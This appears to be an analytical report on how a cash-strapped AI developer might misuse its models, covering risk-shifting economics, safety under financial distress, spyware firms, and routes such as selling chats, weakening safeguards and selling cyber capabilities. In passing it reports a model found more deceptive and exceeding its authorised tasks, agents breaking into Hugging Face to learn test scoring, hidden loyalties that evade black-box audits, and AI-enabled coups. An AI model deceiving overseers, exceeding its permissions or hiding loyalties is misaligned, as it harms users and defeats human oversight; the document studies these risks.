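The table treats the owners as one person, but in a real company the people who would profit from misuse may not be the ones who could order it. Founders usually matter most. They often control the board or the technical staff, and their ordinary shares are paid last, so those shares become worthless first and gain a great deal if the company recovers.

Preferred shareholders behave somewhat like lenders while the company is worth less than they are owed, and like other owners once it is worth more. A venture fund invested in dozens of companies can accept the failure of one, so it may encourage a bold but lawful bet. But it has a reason to stop an unlawful bet, because a scandal would hurt its dealings with the other companies and with its own investors.

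Lenders to the failing company would lose 32 from the gamble, so they would try to prevent it. But they may support misuse that is certain to bring in money. If a disreputable buyer offered 90 for the weights of a company whose assets would otherwise fetch 60, the lenders would collect an extra 30 and the owners would still get nothing. The lenders would then be pushing for the harmful sale, and an owner with a conscience may resist it.

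Employees of young companies often hold options, which give them the right to buy shares at a fixed price. An option to buy at $10 is worth little when the share is worth $2, and it becomes valuable only if the company recovers. This gives staff a reason to like gambles too, but an engineer who owns 0.01% of the company would gain only 0.002 from the gamble in the table, far less than a good reference is worth. The larger risk is that someone who expects to be dismissed stops guarding the weights carefully, or takes a copy. Employees who can easily find other work also tend to leave early, so the company loses some of the people best placed to refuse an order.

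### Losing the race

A founder can be desperate even without debts. People who joined the industry to build the most capable AI may mind falling behind or losing control to an acquirer more than losing their shares. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how this kind of competition affects safety. Firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger share of its own into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

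Firms keep racing when there are more than a critical number of them, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. Limited liability has a similar effect, since in both cases the decision-maker ignores a loss that does not depend on their own choice.

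In this model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, extra resources can lower the risk of catastrophe, because developers have enough to work on safety as well as speed, while above it they raise the risk. A general shortage of funding could therefore make a small group of developers more dangerous and a crowded field safer. The result concerns resources across the industry, so it does not show what a single developer would do if it ran short while its rivals stayed well funded.

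An earlier paper by one of the same economists, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), is more useful on that point. In its model, each firm decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make a firm more competitive but can raise the risk of a catastrophe that hits everyone. That risk depends only on the loosest restrictions any firm adopts, so the other firms can match them without adding to it. All the firms end up with the same restrictions, and the most reckless firm's preferences determine how loose they are. A developer that must win to survive could be that firm, and its rivals would then copy its restrictions.

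The two models differ on whether the failure of such a developer would reduce risk. In the 2026 model, having fewer firms lowers the risk. In the 2025 model, two rivals can be more reckless than three, because a small advantage is more likely to decide the contest. Neither model includes bankruptcy, so neither covers what happens to the failed firm's weights.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the bleakest assumption, that when coming second seems infinitely bad, dismantling safeguards to go faster is rational. Some governments may think this way about a rival country. The assumption is less convincing for a founder, who can usually start another company or take a senior job at the competitor that won.

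### What holds people back

Limited liability protects shareholders' savings from the company's creditors but does not keep a manager out of prison. A manager who owns 10% of the failing company gains 2 on average from the gamble. A 50% chance of a personal penalty worth more than 4 would outweigh this gain. If the chance of being caught were only 5%, the penalty would have to be worth more than 40. Better detection can therefore replace much harsher punishment, which matters for an offence that may leave nothing visibly missing. The threat of punishment also works only if the act is illegal, and some harmful sales and releases are legal.

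Career prospects can similarly deter misuse. Investors and employers often forgive an honest failure, and Character.AI's founders had moved to Google two years before the company went bankrupt. A founder known for selling private chats would have more trouble raising money or finding work. This matters less to someone who has already lost their reputation or does not plan to work again.

Many people at AI developers also believe that their models could be dangerous, and some would refuse to misuse them at any price. The calculations above leave this out, and it may well matter more than the money. But founders who believe the world will be safer if their own company survives may talk themselves into a sale they would condemn if a competitor made it.

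The hope of a buyout gives even a cynical owner a reason to wait. Suppose the failing company's owners see a 25% chance that a buyer will pay off the debts and give them 80. Waiting is then worth 20 to them, the same as the gamble. A serious buyer will inspect the company, and evidence of leaked chats or a second copy of the weights could end the deal. The owners lose this reason to wait when the last bidder walks away, possibly weeks before the cash runs out.

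## Checking the argument against what distressed firms have done

Companies that are short of money tend to become less safe, but many of them avoid the bold bets that risk-shifting theory predicts. Economists have looked for both kinds of behaviour in airlines, factories, oil companies and banks. None of those businesses owned anything much like a model's weights. Spyware sellers are a closer comparison, and at least one considered dangerous sales when its cash ran low.

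### Safety when money is short

Airlines are useful to study because crashes are hard to hide. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) tested whether the profit margins of 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986 predicted their accidents the following year, controlling for flight length, experience and the general improvement in air safety. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average record of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

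The link between profit and safety was stronger when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, so it is unlikely to be explained by some airlines having managers who were bad at both. The effect seemed to come from the smaller airlines. Profit had no clear effect on accidents at the largest ones, perhaps because the regulator inspected them more closely. Accidents were too rare to confirm this difference, but it was clear in reports of less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986. At the smaller airlines, one extra percentage point of profit margin went with 4–8% fewer incidents.

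A later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found a less simple pattern. According to BYU, where its author Peter Madsen worked, airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% by which an airline's results differed from its profit goal, the likelihood of an accident fell by 7%. Managers close to a target may be the most tempted to cut back on safety, because a small saving can decide whether they reach it. By this logic, an AI developer slightly short of the revenue it promised investors could be a greater worry than one that has already missed by a wide margin.

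*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) studied injuries at more than 25,000 US workplaces belonging to 2,251 companies from 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by about 22% of its assets (one standard deviation), injuries were 5.6% above the average rate the following year, and injuries serious enough to keep someone off work were 6.5% higher. Debt in later years did not predict earlier injuries, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the debt.

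Heavily indebted companies could still differ from others in some way that the data miss, so Cohn and Wardlaw also looked at three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

- a 2004 tax holiday that let companies bring foreign profits home cheaply
- the credit crisis of 2007–08, which hurt companies whose debts happened to fall due at that moment
- swings in the oil price, which changed how much money oil producers could spend on their other businesses

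All three tests pointed the same way. A one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would reduce injuries by roughly 8–12%. The oil test is the weakest because it covers only 19 oil producers. Cohn and Wardlaw concede that an unobserved factor could explain the results, but it would have to produce matching results in three unrelated events.

They suggest that safety is easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. The same is true of testing a model for dangerous abilities. A month of testing that finds nothing may look like a waste to an executive who needs a product to sell.

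Lenders can make this worse. Many loan agreements contain covenants, which are conditions such as keeping the company's net worth above a set level. Breaking one lets the lender demand early repayment or impose new terms. *Debt Covenant Violations and Employee Safety* (Chatterjee, Hass and Hribar, 2023) compared companies on either side of a covenant's threshold, using data on 2,049 US companies from 2000 to 2017. Accidents rose by 22% in the year after a breach, and safety penalties by 83%. Part of the rise could reflect closer inspection, because the data come from the workplace regulator's enforcement actions. The increase in accidents appeared only among companies with no credit rating or very high debts. It was smaller where unions were strong, so staff who can object without losing their jobs may be a safeguard.

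Strong demand can also make firms less careful. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that injuries and rule-breaking at US metal mines rose when metal prices did, because stopping work for safety then cost more in lost sales. Injuries fell when a price change gave a mine more cash without making its own output more valuable. An AI developer with booming demand may thus skimp on testing because delays would lose it more sales, while a nearly bankrupt developer may do so because it is short of cash.

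These studies, along with Boomhower's work on oil producers who had to post bonds against environmental damage, make it plausible that a struggling AI developer would neglect security or shorten its tests. The effects are mostly modest, though, and they concern accidents, such as a crash after an airline puts off maintenance, rather than deliberate misuse, such as an executive secretly selling a dangerous model.

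### Bold bets

Evidence that distressed companies deliberately gamble is harder to find. Companies normally put off investments when the future is unusually uncertain, because they can learn more by waiting. *Empirical Evidence of Risk Shifting in Financially Distressed Firms* (Eisdorfer, 2008) found, using 40 years of data, that distressed companies instead invested more when uncertainty rose, and that their investments created less value at such times. This fits risk-shifting, but Eisdorfer inferred the motive from the timing of the investment and did not observe how risky each project was.

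Andrade and Kaplan (1998), in *How Costly Is Financial (Not Economic) Distress?*, examined 31 companies that had taken on heavy debts in buyouts and similar deals and then struggled to pay. The companies cut investment and sold assets at low prices, but Andrade and Kaplan found no sign of significant risk-shifting. Almost all of the companies still made an operating profit. An AI developer whose computing bill exceeds its revenue differs because writing off its debts would not make it viable.

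Company pension funds offer another test. When a US employer goes bankrupt with an underfunded pension, a government insurer takes over much of the obligation. The owners of a failing company could therefore put the fund into shares, benefit if prices rose and leave the insurer with the shortfall if they fell. But *Risk Shifting versus Risk Management* (Rauh, 2009) found that companies with weak credit ratings and poorly funded pensions put more of their pension money into cash and government debt, while healthy companies put more into shares.

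*Risk shifting in pension investment* challenges that conclusion. It argues that a company gains from gambling with its pension fund only when the company is in distress and the fund is severely short of money, and it finds evidence of risk-shifting under those conditions. Risk-shifting was a smaller problem in the United Kingdom, where the pension insurer charges more for riskier plans.

The cleanest evidence against the theory comes from oil and gas companies, which drill exploratory wells to test new ground and development wells to extend known fields. In the sample used in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?* (Gilje, 2016), 26.4% of exploratory wells failed, against 4.3% of development wells, so the share of spending on exploration is a direct measure of risk. Across 184 companies, that share was 21.6% lower in years when a company's debt was in the highest quarter of the sample. Companies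 also became more cautious in the years before they declared bankruptcy.

Gilje then used the oil price collapses of 1998 and 2008, which suddenly made some companies' debts much larger relative to their value. These companies cut their riskier drilling relative to the others, and those with bank loans, debts due soon and strict covenants cut it most. The banks' contracts did not restrict exploration, so the banks seem to have influenced it indirectly through the loans' financial conditions.

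### The savings and loan crisis

The savings and loan associations that Akerlof and Romer studied lent mainly for housing, and high interest rates around 1980 made hundreds of them insolvent. Many stayed open, partly because closing them would have exhausted the government fund that guaranteed their deposits. In 1982 that fund had $6.3 billion, while the insolvent institutions had assets of $220 billion. The figures in the table come from the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the US agency that insures bank deposits. The last column is the estimated cost divided by the assets of the institutions that failed.

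| Year | Insolvent institutions | Failures | Estimated cost of failures | Cost per $100 of assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 43 | 11 | $0.2 billion | $12 |
| 1982 | 415 | 73 | $1.5 billion | $7 |
| 1984 | 695 | 26 | $0.9 billion | $16 |
| 1986 | 672 | 65 | $9.1 billion | $52 |
| 1988 | 508 | 190 | $46.7 billion | $48 |

According to the FDIC, the number of insolvent savings and loans peaked at 705 in 1985, when regulators closed only 54. Failures then became much more expensive. Akerlof and Romer argued that managers used the years of delay to gamble or take money out. Falling property prices also increased the losses. The Chicago Fed's *Ex ante risk and ex post collapse of S&Ls in the 1980s* reports that the government had recognised losses of more than $125 billion by early 1992.

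Even here, not every institution gambled. In the mid-1980s, those that later recovered kept their risks low, while those that never recovered grew fast and took big risks.

### Who can see the trouble and stop it

Outside control explains much of the conflict between these findings. *In the Path of the Storm* (Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa, 2019) studied US industrial companies hit by hurricanes, which push a company towards failure however careful its managers are. It compared companies that had been healthy before the storm with companies that were already weak. Moderately distressed companies moved into riskier lines of business with poor prospects, which made them more likely to fail over the next ten years. The most distressed companies became, if anything, more cautious. These companies had typically broken loan covenants, which let their lenders intervene.

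Secrecy also matters. An earlier paper by the same economists, *Can Creditors Restrict Managerial Investment Behavior in Distressed Firms?* (Pryshchepa, Aretz and Banerjee, 2012), measured a company's real distress by how many years remained before it went bankrupt, and its visible distress by a standard accounting score that lenders use to predict bankruptcy. It found that only companies that hid their distress took more risk.

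A private AI developer funded mainly by shareholders may be more like the companies that gambled than like Gilje's oil producers. Outsiders rarely see its accounts, and it may have no bank loan with covenants. Investors with board seats can watch a developer closely, but unlike lenders, they share in the gains from a gamble. Denes (2018) found risk-shifting among distressed start-ups whose venture capital backers had government funding that worked like debt.

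Concern for reputation may also explain some of the caution. Gilje notes that a company with a good reputation can borrow again, and its managers have careers to protect. But this concern discourages visible recklessness much more than it discourages quiet cuts to safety.

A lender who wants repayment will usually oppose an expensive gamble but welcome lower costs. This is why the same covenants could lead oil companies to drill more cautiously and also cause more workers to be injured in factories. A lender with power over an AI developer might therefore block a huge new training run but approve dismissing half the security team.

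A lender would see the sale of a model to a dubious customer as more like the asset sales that Andrade and Kaplan observed than like a risky oil well. Lenders' caution about drilling is therefore poor evidence that they would stop such a sale.

### Spyware companies

Some spyware companies, which sell governments software that breaks into phones and reads their contents, have run out of money. Like AI developers, these companies own a dangerous product that is easy to copy, and they decide who may buy it.

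NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes the Pegasus spyware, had about $500 million of debt when the US government blacklisted it in November 2021. In June 2022 the Financial Times reported that NSO had made no new sales for months and was struggling to pay its staff. Its chief executive, Shalev Hulio, had proposed selling again to customers it considered high-risk. Berkeley Research Group, a consultancy that had taken over management of the investment fund that owned most of NSO, resisted the proposal. The newspaper did not report a completed sale.

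The Financial Times later reported that Credit Suisse and other creditors had pressed the consultancy to let NSO keep pursuing new customers, even after the blacklisting. The theory predicts this conflict when a harmful sale would help repay a loan. Israel's government had more power than either side because NSO needed its permission to export. According to the Israeli newspaper Calcalist, the government cut the list of countries that could buy such tools from 102 to 37 that same month.

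NSO survived. Hulio stepped down in August 2022 as the company laid off about 100 employees. Its lenders foreclosed on the parent company, and a co-founder, Omri Lavie, emerged as the owner in 2023. In May 2025 a US jury ordered NSO to pay WhatsApp about $168 million for hacking its users. A judge cut the award to $4 million in October but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again. That month NSO confirmed that American investors had bought control.

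Hacking Team, an Italian rival, already had questionable customers before it was in financial trouble. Internal files that an intruder published in 2015 showed sales to Sudan and Ethiopia, among others. Italy withdrew the company's general export licence the next year. Motherboard, a technology news site, reported in 2018 that an investor with links to Saudi Arabia had kept the company going by taking a 20% stake. In 2019 a buyer merged Hacking Team into a new company, Memento Labs. In 2025 the security company Kaspersky traced spyware attacks in Russia and Belarus to a Memento product, and Memento's chief executive acknowledged that the software was the company's.

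The German company FinFisher closed after filing for insolvency in 2022, while prosecutors were investigating whether it had exported spyware to Turkey without a licence. The prosecutors charged four former managers in 2023. The alleged sale came years before the insolvency, so the case is not evidence that financial distress caused the sale.

NSO is the only one of these cases in which a cash shortage appears to have prompted a proposal for riskier sales. At Hacking Team and FinFisher, the alleged or documented misconduct came first and contributed to the financial trouble. For an AI developer, a history of selling to dangerous customers may therefore be a better warning sign than having little cash left. Hacking Team's later history also suggests that it matters who rescues a failing firm, since the investor most willing to pay can be one with its own interest in the product.

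Spyware stops working when phone makers fix the flaws it exploits, so customers need constant updates and a seller can cut them off. This gave regulators an advantage over the spyware companies that they would lack over a buyer of AI weights, because copied weights don't need such updates.

### AI developers under pressure

In August 2026 OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether its models could cause catastrophic harm. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, described the move as part of a restructuring. OpenAI was not close to running out of cash, though the move looks like the cuts that Cohn and Wardlaw's work would predict from a company short of it. A company can also close a team and give its work to others, so the number of teams is a poor measure of how much testing gets done.

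A month later, OpenAI made a decision that points the other way when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI was seeking new investment that month, and a new model would presumably have helped attract it.

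This is evidence that OpenAI was willing to delay a product on safety grounds, but it had reasons besides safety. Business customers do not want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and a public failure could have scared off investors. OpenAI could also withstand the delay until it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, whereas a developer with two months of cash might not have survived it.

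The two decisions are therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if it were close to failing. Better evidence would be internal records showing how long testers had with each model, whether executives overruled them, and whether either changed as the company's cash ran low. If a company shortened its tests only after a funding round collapsed, that would support the argument much more strongly than a reorganisation at a company with years of funding.

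As of December 2026, no AI developer has been publicly documented using or selling a model's dangerous capabilities to escape financial failure. This is only mildly reassuring, because few developers with powerful models have failed and a secret sale would be hard to detect. If one in five failing developers misused its models and outsiders discovered half of those cases, the chance of discovering misuse at any one failure would be 10%, and the chance of having discovered none after four failures would be about 66% (0.9⁴).

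## Listing the ways a developer could turn its models into money or power

An assessor checking on a struggling AI developer needs a list of specific ways it could turn its models into money or power. These range from showing more adverts, which is lawful and often harmless, to breaking into other companies' networks. They differ in how quickly they bring in cash, how many people have to cooperate, how easily outsiders would notice, and whether anyone could undo the damage. Most are too slow to help a company with six weeks of cash left, though one with a year left could try almost any of them.

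### Earning more from users

Character.AI is the best-documented case of a chatbot company trying to earn more from its users as it ran out of money. The details come from the chief executive's court declaration, as reported in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026). Adverts brought in about $0.5 million in July 2025, their first full month, and about $2.5 million in August 2026, nearly half of that month's revenue. The company agreed new revenue-sharing terms with a large advertising provider in March 2026 and introduced in-app purchases around the same time. According to Bot Mutiny, it also moved its chatbots to cheaper chips and cut staff.

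None of this was misuse in itself. Koebler calls it "enshittification", slang for making a product worse to make more money from it, and adds that it did not work. Users can see the adverts and leave if they dislike them.

Advertising did not work for Character.AI because it earned too little per user. The company's roughly 12 million monthly users spent an average of two hours a day on the service, but adverts earned only about 21 cents per user per month, or a third of a cent per hour of use. To break even in August, the company would have needed more than four times as much advertising revenue.

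Keeping people on the app for longer would not have closed the gap either, and would have widened it unless the extra time led users to spend unusually large amounts. An extra hour of use costs a social network almost nothing, but a chatbot company pays for the computing behind every reply. Character.AI spent about 58 cents per user per month on computing in 2026, and its total revenue in August, its best month, was 44 cents per user.

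These are averages, and a company can focus on the few users who spend the most, some of whom may be lonely or very attached to a particular character. If the company has its chatbot plead with such a user to stay, and then charges for the next hour, it exploits that attachment even if every charge is lawful. An assessor could ask whether the company's staff had warned that a design was harming people, and whether managers went ahead anyway.

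A company could also win back customers by loosening its age limits, but Character.AI tightened them. Starting in October 2025, it restricted open-ended chats for under-18s over several months, then ended them. It was facing lawsuits from families who said their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform (CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). This suggests that legal pressure can outweigh the need for cash, at least when regulators and the press are already watching.

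### Selling or mining private conversations

People tell chatbots about their health, relationships and work. A developer can profit from these records without selling them, for example by using what users confide to target adverts. This may be lawful if the company's privacy policy allows it, but it is misuse if the company promised not to. The online counselling service BetterHelp agreed in 2023 to pay $7.8 million after the US Federal Trade Commission accused it of sharing clients' health information with Facebook and other companies for advertising, despite its promises of privacy. BetterHelp was not close to failing, so financial distress is not the only motive.

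Selling a copy of the records would bring in money faster. It takes someone who can export the database and someone who can sign for the payment. Users might find out only if their conversations turned up elsewhere, and by then nobody could recall the copies. Rijo (2026), in *What the therapist bot heard*, reports that the Consumer Federation of America warned in Character.AI's bankruptcy that advertising technology firms and data brokers could exploit the chats.

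Ordinary chats may sell for less than desperate managers hope. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the deal that a buyer signed in November. The $10 million price is about six cents for each of the roughly 163 million users Character.AI has had, and it covers more than the chats. A secret buyer might pay far more for the records of particular people, such as officials or executives, so a small export can be more worrying than a large one.

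### Releasing early or weakening safeguards

Safeguards use computing power and staff time, and they lead a developer to turn away some paying customers. A developer could therefore save money and raise revenue by weakening them.

OpenAI's published figures give a sense of how far a developer could weaken its safeguards. OpenAI tested its Astra model with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden cybersecurity requests, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Returning to the older refusal rate would let through nearly five times as many of these requests. OpenAI also applies stricter limits and closer monitoring to accounts it considers higher-risk.

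Relaxing the account limits or ignoring the monitoring alerts takes only a manager's decision, while making a model refuse less often usually takes new training or a change to its instructions. Outside testers can repeat the jailbreak tests and notice if refusals fall, but they cannot tell from the model's answers whether anyone still reads the alerts. A company can restore the limits within a day, but it cannot take back the help customers have already received.

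Early release needs more people, because engineers have to prepare the service and safety staff have to accept shorter tests or be overruled. In April 2025, for example, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models, down from months. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, while the newspaper attributed the change to competition. The company was raising money easily at the time, so shorter tests are a weak sign of financial trouble. They still matter to an assessor because the danger to the public is the same whatever the motive.

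An early release can bring in subscriptions within weeks. If something goes wrong, the company can withdraw a hosted model but not weights it has published.

### Selling to buyers the company used to refuse

Some developers already turn down money for safety reasons. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their own software. In November it announced the successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, which organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for. Anyone can buy Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology.

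Anthropic therefore gives up revenue from customers who want the less restricted version but do not qualify. There is no public estimate of how much, but the company could collect it by approving more applications, without training anything new. Anthropic can afford to forgo this revenue, but a developer with two months of cash left might decide to approve more customers.

The hacking abilities a developer could sell already exist. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network had stronger security controls than an earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Claude Mythos Preview had become the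 first model to complete the institute's test on a small, weakly defended network only that April.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

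The institute ran the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. The developer controls those safeguards, so the result is a good guide to what it could do with the models, though a poor one to what a member of the public could do with the released version.

The test had other limits that apply to any user, since no security team was defending the network and a setup error gave the models a head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation from before the December result, concluded that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Astra scored 52% at evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A buyer could probably use Astra against many ordinary companies but would risk being caught by a good security team.

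If a developer sells such abilities as hosted access, a board that discovers the deal can end it. Unless the customer pays in advance, the money comes in only as they use the model. The spyware maker NSO considered this kind of sale when it could hardly pay its staff. A sale of weights brings in a single large payment and could involve as few as two or three people, but nobody can undo it.

The price of a model's weights depends on how far the model is ahead of those that anyone can download free. The best open models trail the leading ones by some months, so a secret buyer is paying mainly for that lead, and the weights lose value quickly as open models catch up. Character.AI, which adapted open models, had no such lead to sell. The danger of secret sales therefore comes mostly from developers near the frontier, or from those whose models have a specialised and dangerous skill.

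### Using the models for trading or intrusion

A developer could use an unreleased model to make money directly instead of selling to customers. It could trade on financial markets, but that requires capital. A company with $12 million in the bank that is losing $8 million a month will run out in six weeks. To pay for one more month, it would have to make a 67% profit in those six weeks with money it also needs for its bills. Large investment firms use capable models too, which makes such a return even less likely.

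Trading on secrets would give the developer a real advantage. Corporate customers type unannounced results and merger plans into chatbots, and trading on this information would probably break securities law and the customers' contracts. A model that finds companies' security flaws also produces valuable information. In 2016 the security company MedSec found flaws in St. Jude Medical's heart devices and took them to the investment firm Muddy Waters, which bet against St. Jude's shares before publishing the findings and gave MedSec a share of the profit. MedSec used human researchers, and a cyber-capable model could make such work much cheaper.

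A developer could use its models to break into other companies' systems and steal trade secrets or demand a ransom, which is plainly criminal. The UK result suggests that it might need very few people to do so. One insider with access to an unrestricted model could do work that used to take a team of specialists. OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test, so this was a failure of control and not a scheme by management.

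No AI developer is known to have ordered a computer intrusion for money. The proceeds would be hard to put through a company's accounts, and if one employee were caught, the others could go to prison. An intrusion by one or two insiders who want money for themselves is more plausible.

### Persuading users

AI models can be very persuasive when people agree to talk to them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with several kinds of human persuader across 18,978 text conversations. On British policy questions, the models shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours each. The advantage came from how much information the models could supply. When the researchers limited a model to human typing speed and message length, it did no better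 than debaters who had practised against it.

The same team found that the models were more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations for Save the Children. A chatbot company could use the same ability to sell subscriptions or paid extras, and users who spend two hours a day with a chatbot would give it many chances to do so. But Save the Children is a popular cause, and people may resist a chatbot that keeps asking for money for its owner.

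Covert persuasion appears to be much weaker. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Others had an ordinary chatbot, and some of these finished with one openly persuasive conversation.

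| | Covert persuasion for eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for that support | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

The covert version failed mainly because participants rarely discussed basic income with it. They were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, but averaged only two or three about basic income in the whole period. After five weeks, two-thirds had not had any. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% of the covert group still never discussed basic income.

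A chatbot that raises a subject regardless of what users ask is easy to notice. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. The episode is evidence that a very small number of people can alter what a chatbot tells its users, although users noticed this crude change almost immediately.

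Subtle persuasion may work better on subjects that users raise themselves. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and more than half of that shift remained three weeks later. A developer could slant its chatbot's answers about its own products or proposed AI laws in the same way. That could be worth a lot to a company that expects to still exist in two years, but it would not bring in money in time to pay next month's salaries.

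### Hidden loyalties and public dependence

A developer could also train a model to secretly favour its owners. A model that companies and governments use for advice or programming might steer contracts towards the developer, or protect its founders from an investigation, while otherwise behaving normally. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built a narrow hidden loyalty into small research models and found that testing from outside mostly missed it, but checking the training data caught it. There is no public evidence that a commercial developer has done this.

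The concern goes beyond favours. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove an old obstacle to seizing power, which is that it takes many people. Soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can refuse to carry out orders, but AI systems able to do their jobs might simply obey. The paper identifies three dangers:

- Leaders could replace human staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them.
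- Someone could hide a loyalty in systems that other people trust.
- A small group could have exclusive access to abilities such as weapons design, planning and cyberattack.

Davidson, who works at the research organisation Forethought, discusses the argument at length in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview.

One objection is that a coup of this kind could happen only after governments and armies had handed over a great deal of work to AI. They may do so slowly, keep humans in key positions or buy from several developers. A second objection is that the plotters would have to trust the AI completely, because they would have few people left to supervise it. If the AI had aims of its own, they might lose power to it as soon as they had won it. This should deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one might not think that far ahead, and the result would be worse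 for everyone else.

The argument also applies poorly to a failing company. Only the leading developer has exclusive access to the strongest AI, and a developer that cannot pay its computing bill soon loses its lead. Planned Obsolescence, a blog on the future of AI, similarly argues that if AI began to speed up AI research dramatically, the leading company's advantage of a few months could become an enormous gap in ability, and governments might have to rely on that company for their defence. The company would be rich, or could easily become so.

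Davidson and colleagues' point about cooperation does apply to a failing company, on a smaller scale. Misuse that once needed ten willing employees may now need two and a capable model. Control of a company can also be concentrated in a few people. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as letting its founders largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share. Together with employees, the founders can overrule the trust that is supposed to oversee the company's mission. Anthropic is far from failing, but a similar arrangement at a distressed developer would leave few people able to stop a founder.

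A failing developer may have a simpler source of power if public services already depend on its models. It could threaten to shut down unless the government pays. Asking for a rescue and honestly warning that a service will end are both legitimate. But asking for a rescue becomes misuse if the developer has deliberately made it hard for a hospital or ministry to switch suppliers, or if it exaggerates the effects of closing.

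Governments can pay quickly in such a situation. In September 2021 CF Industries halted two British fertiliser plants because natural gas had become too expensive. The plants also supplied most of the country's commercial carbon dioxide, which food producers need, and within a week the government agreed to pay to restart one of them. Most AI developers have less power than CF Industries had, because a customer with hosted access can often move to a rival's model, though moving a large system can take months.

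Planned Obsolescence proposes two ways to limit company power. Developers would have to sell outside access to any model they use internally, and they would have to train models to obey the law and not the company. A third party would check both. The first requirement would make it much harder for a developer to keep exclusive access to a model. Unless it made exceptions, it would also force developers to sell dangerous models like Mythos to anyone, and a company short of cash might use it as an excuse to do so.

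### Comparing the routes

Nobody has measured how long most of these routes take or how many people they need, so those columns are rough estimates.

| Route | Time to bring in cash | People needed | How visible | How reversible | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverts, paid extras, designs that prolong use | Months | A product team | High | Mostly | Adverts and paid extras at Character.AI |
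| Mining chats for advertising | Weeks to months | A small technical team | Low | Future use only | Yes, with health data at BetterHelp |
| Selling chats secretly | Days to weeks | Two or three | Low until the chats surface | No | Not known at an AI developer |
| Weaker safeguards | Days to weeks | One manager, or a small team | Partly, through outside tests | Settings yes, harm no | Not known as a response to a cash shortage |
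| Early release | Weeks | Dozens at a large developer | Release high, missing tests low | Yes if hosted, no if published | Shorter testing reported at OpenAI in 2025 |
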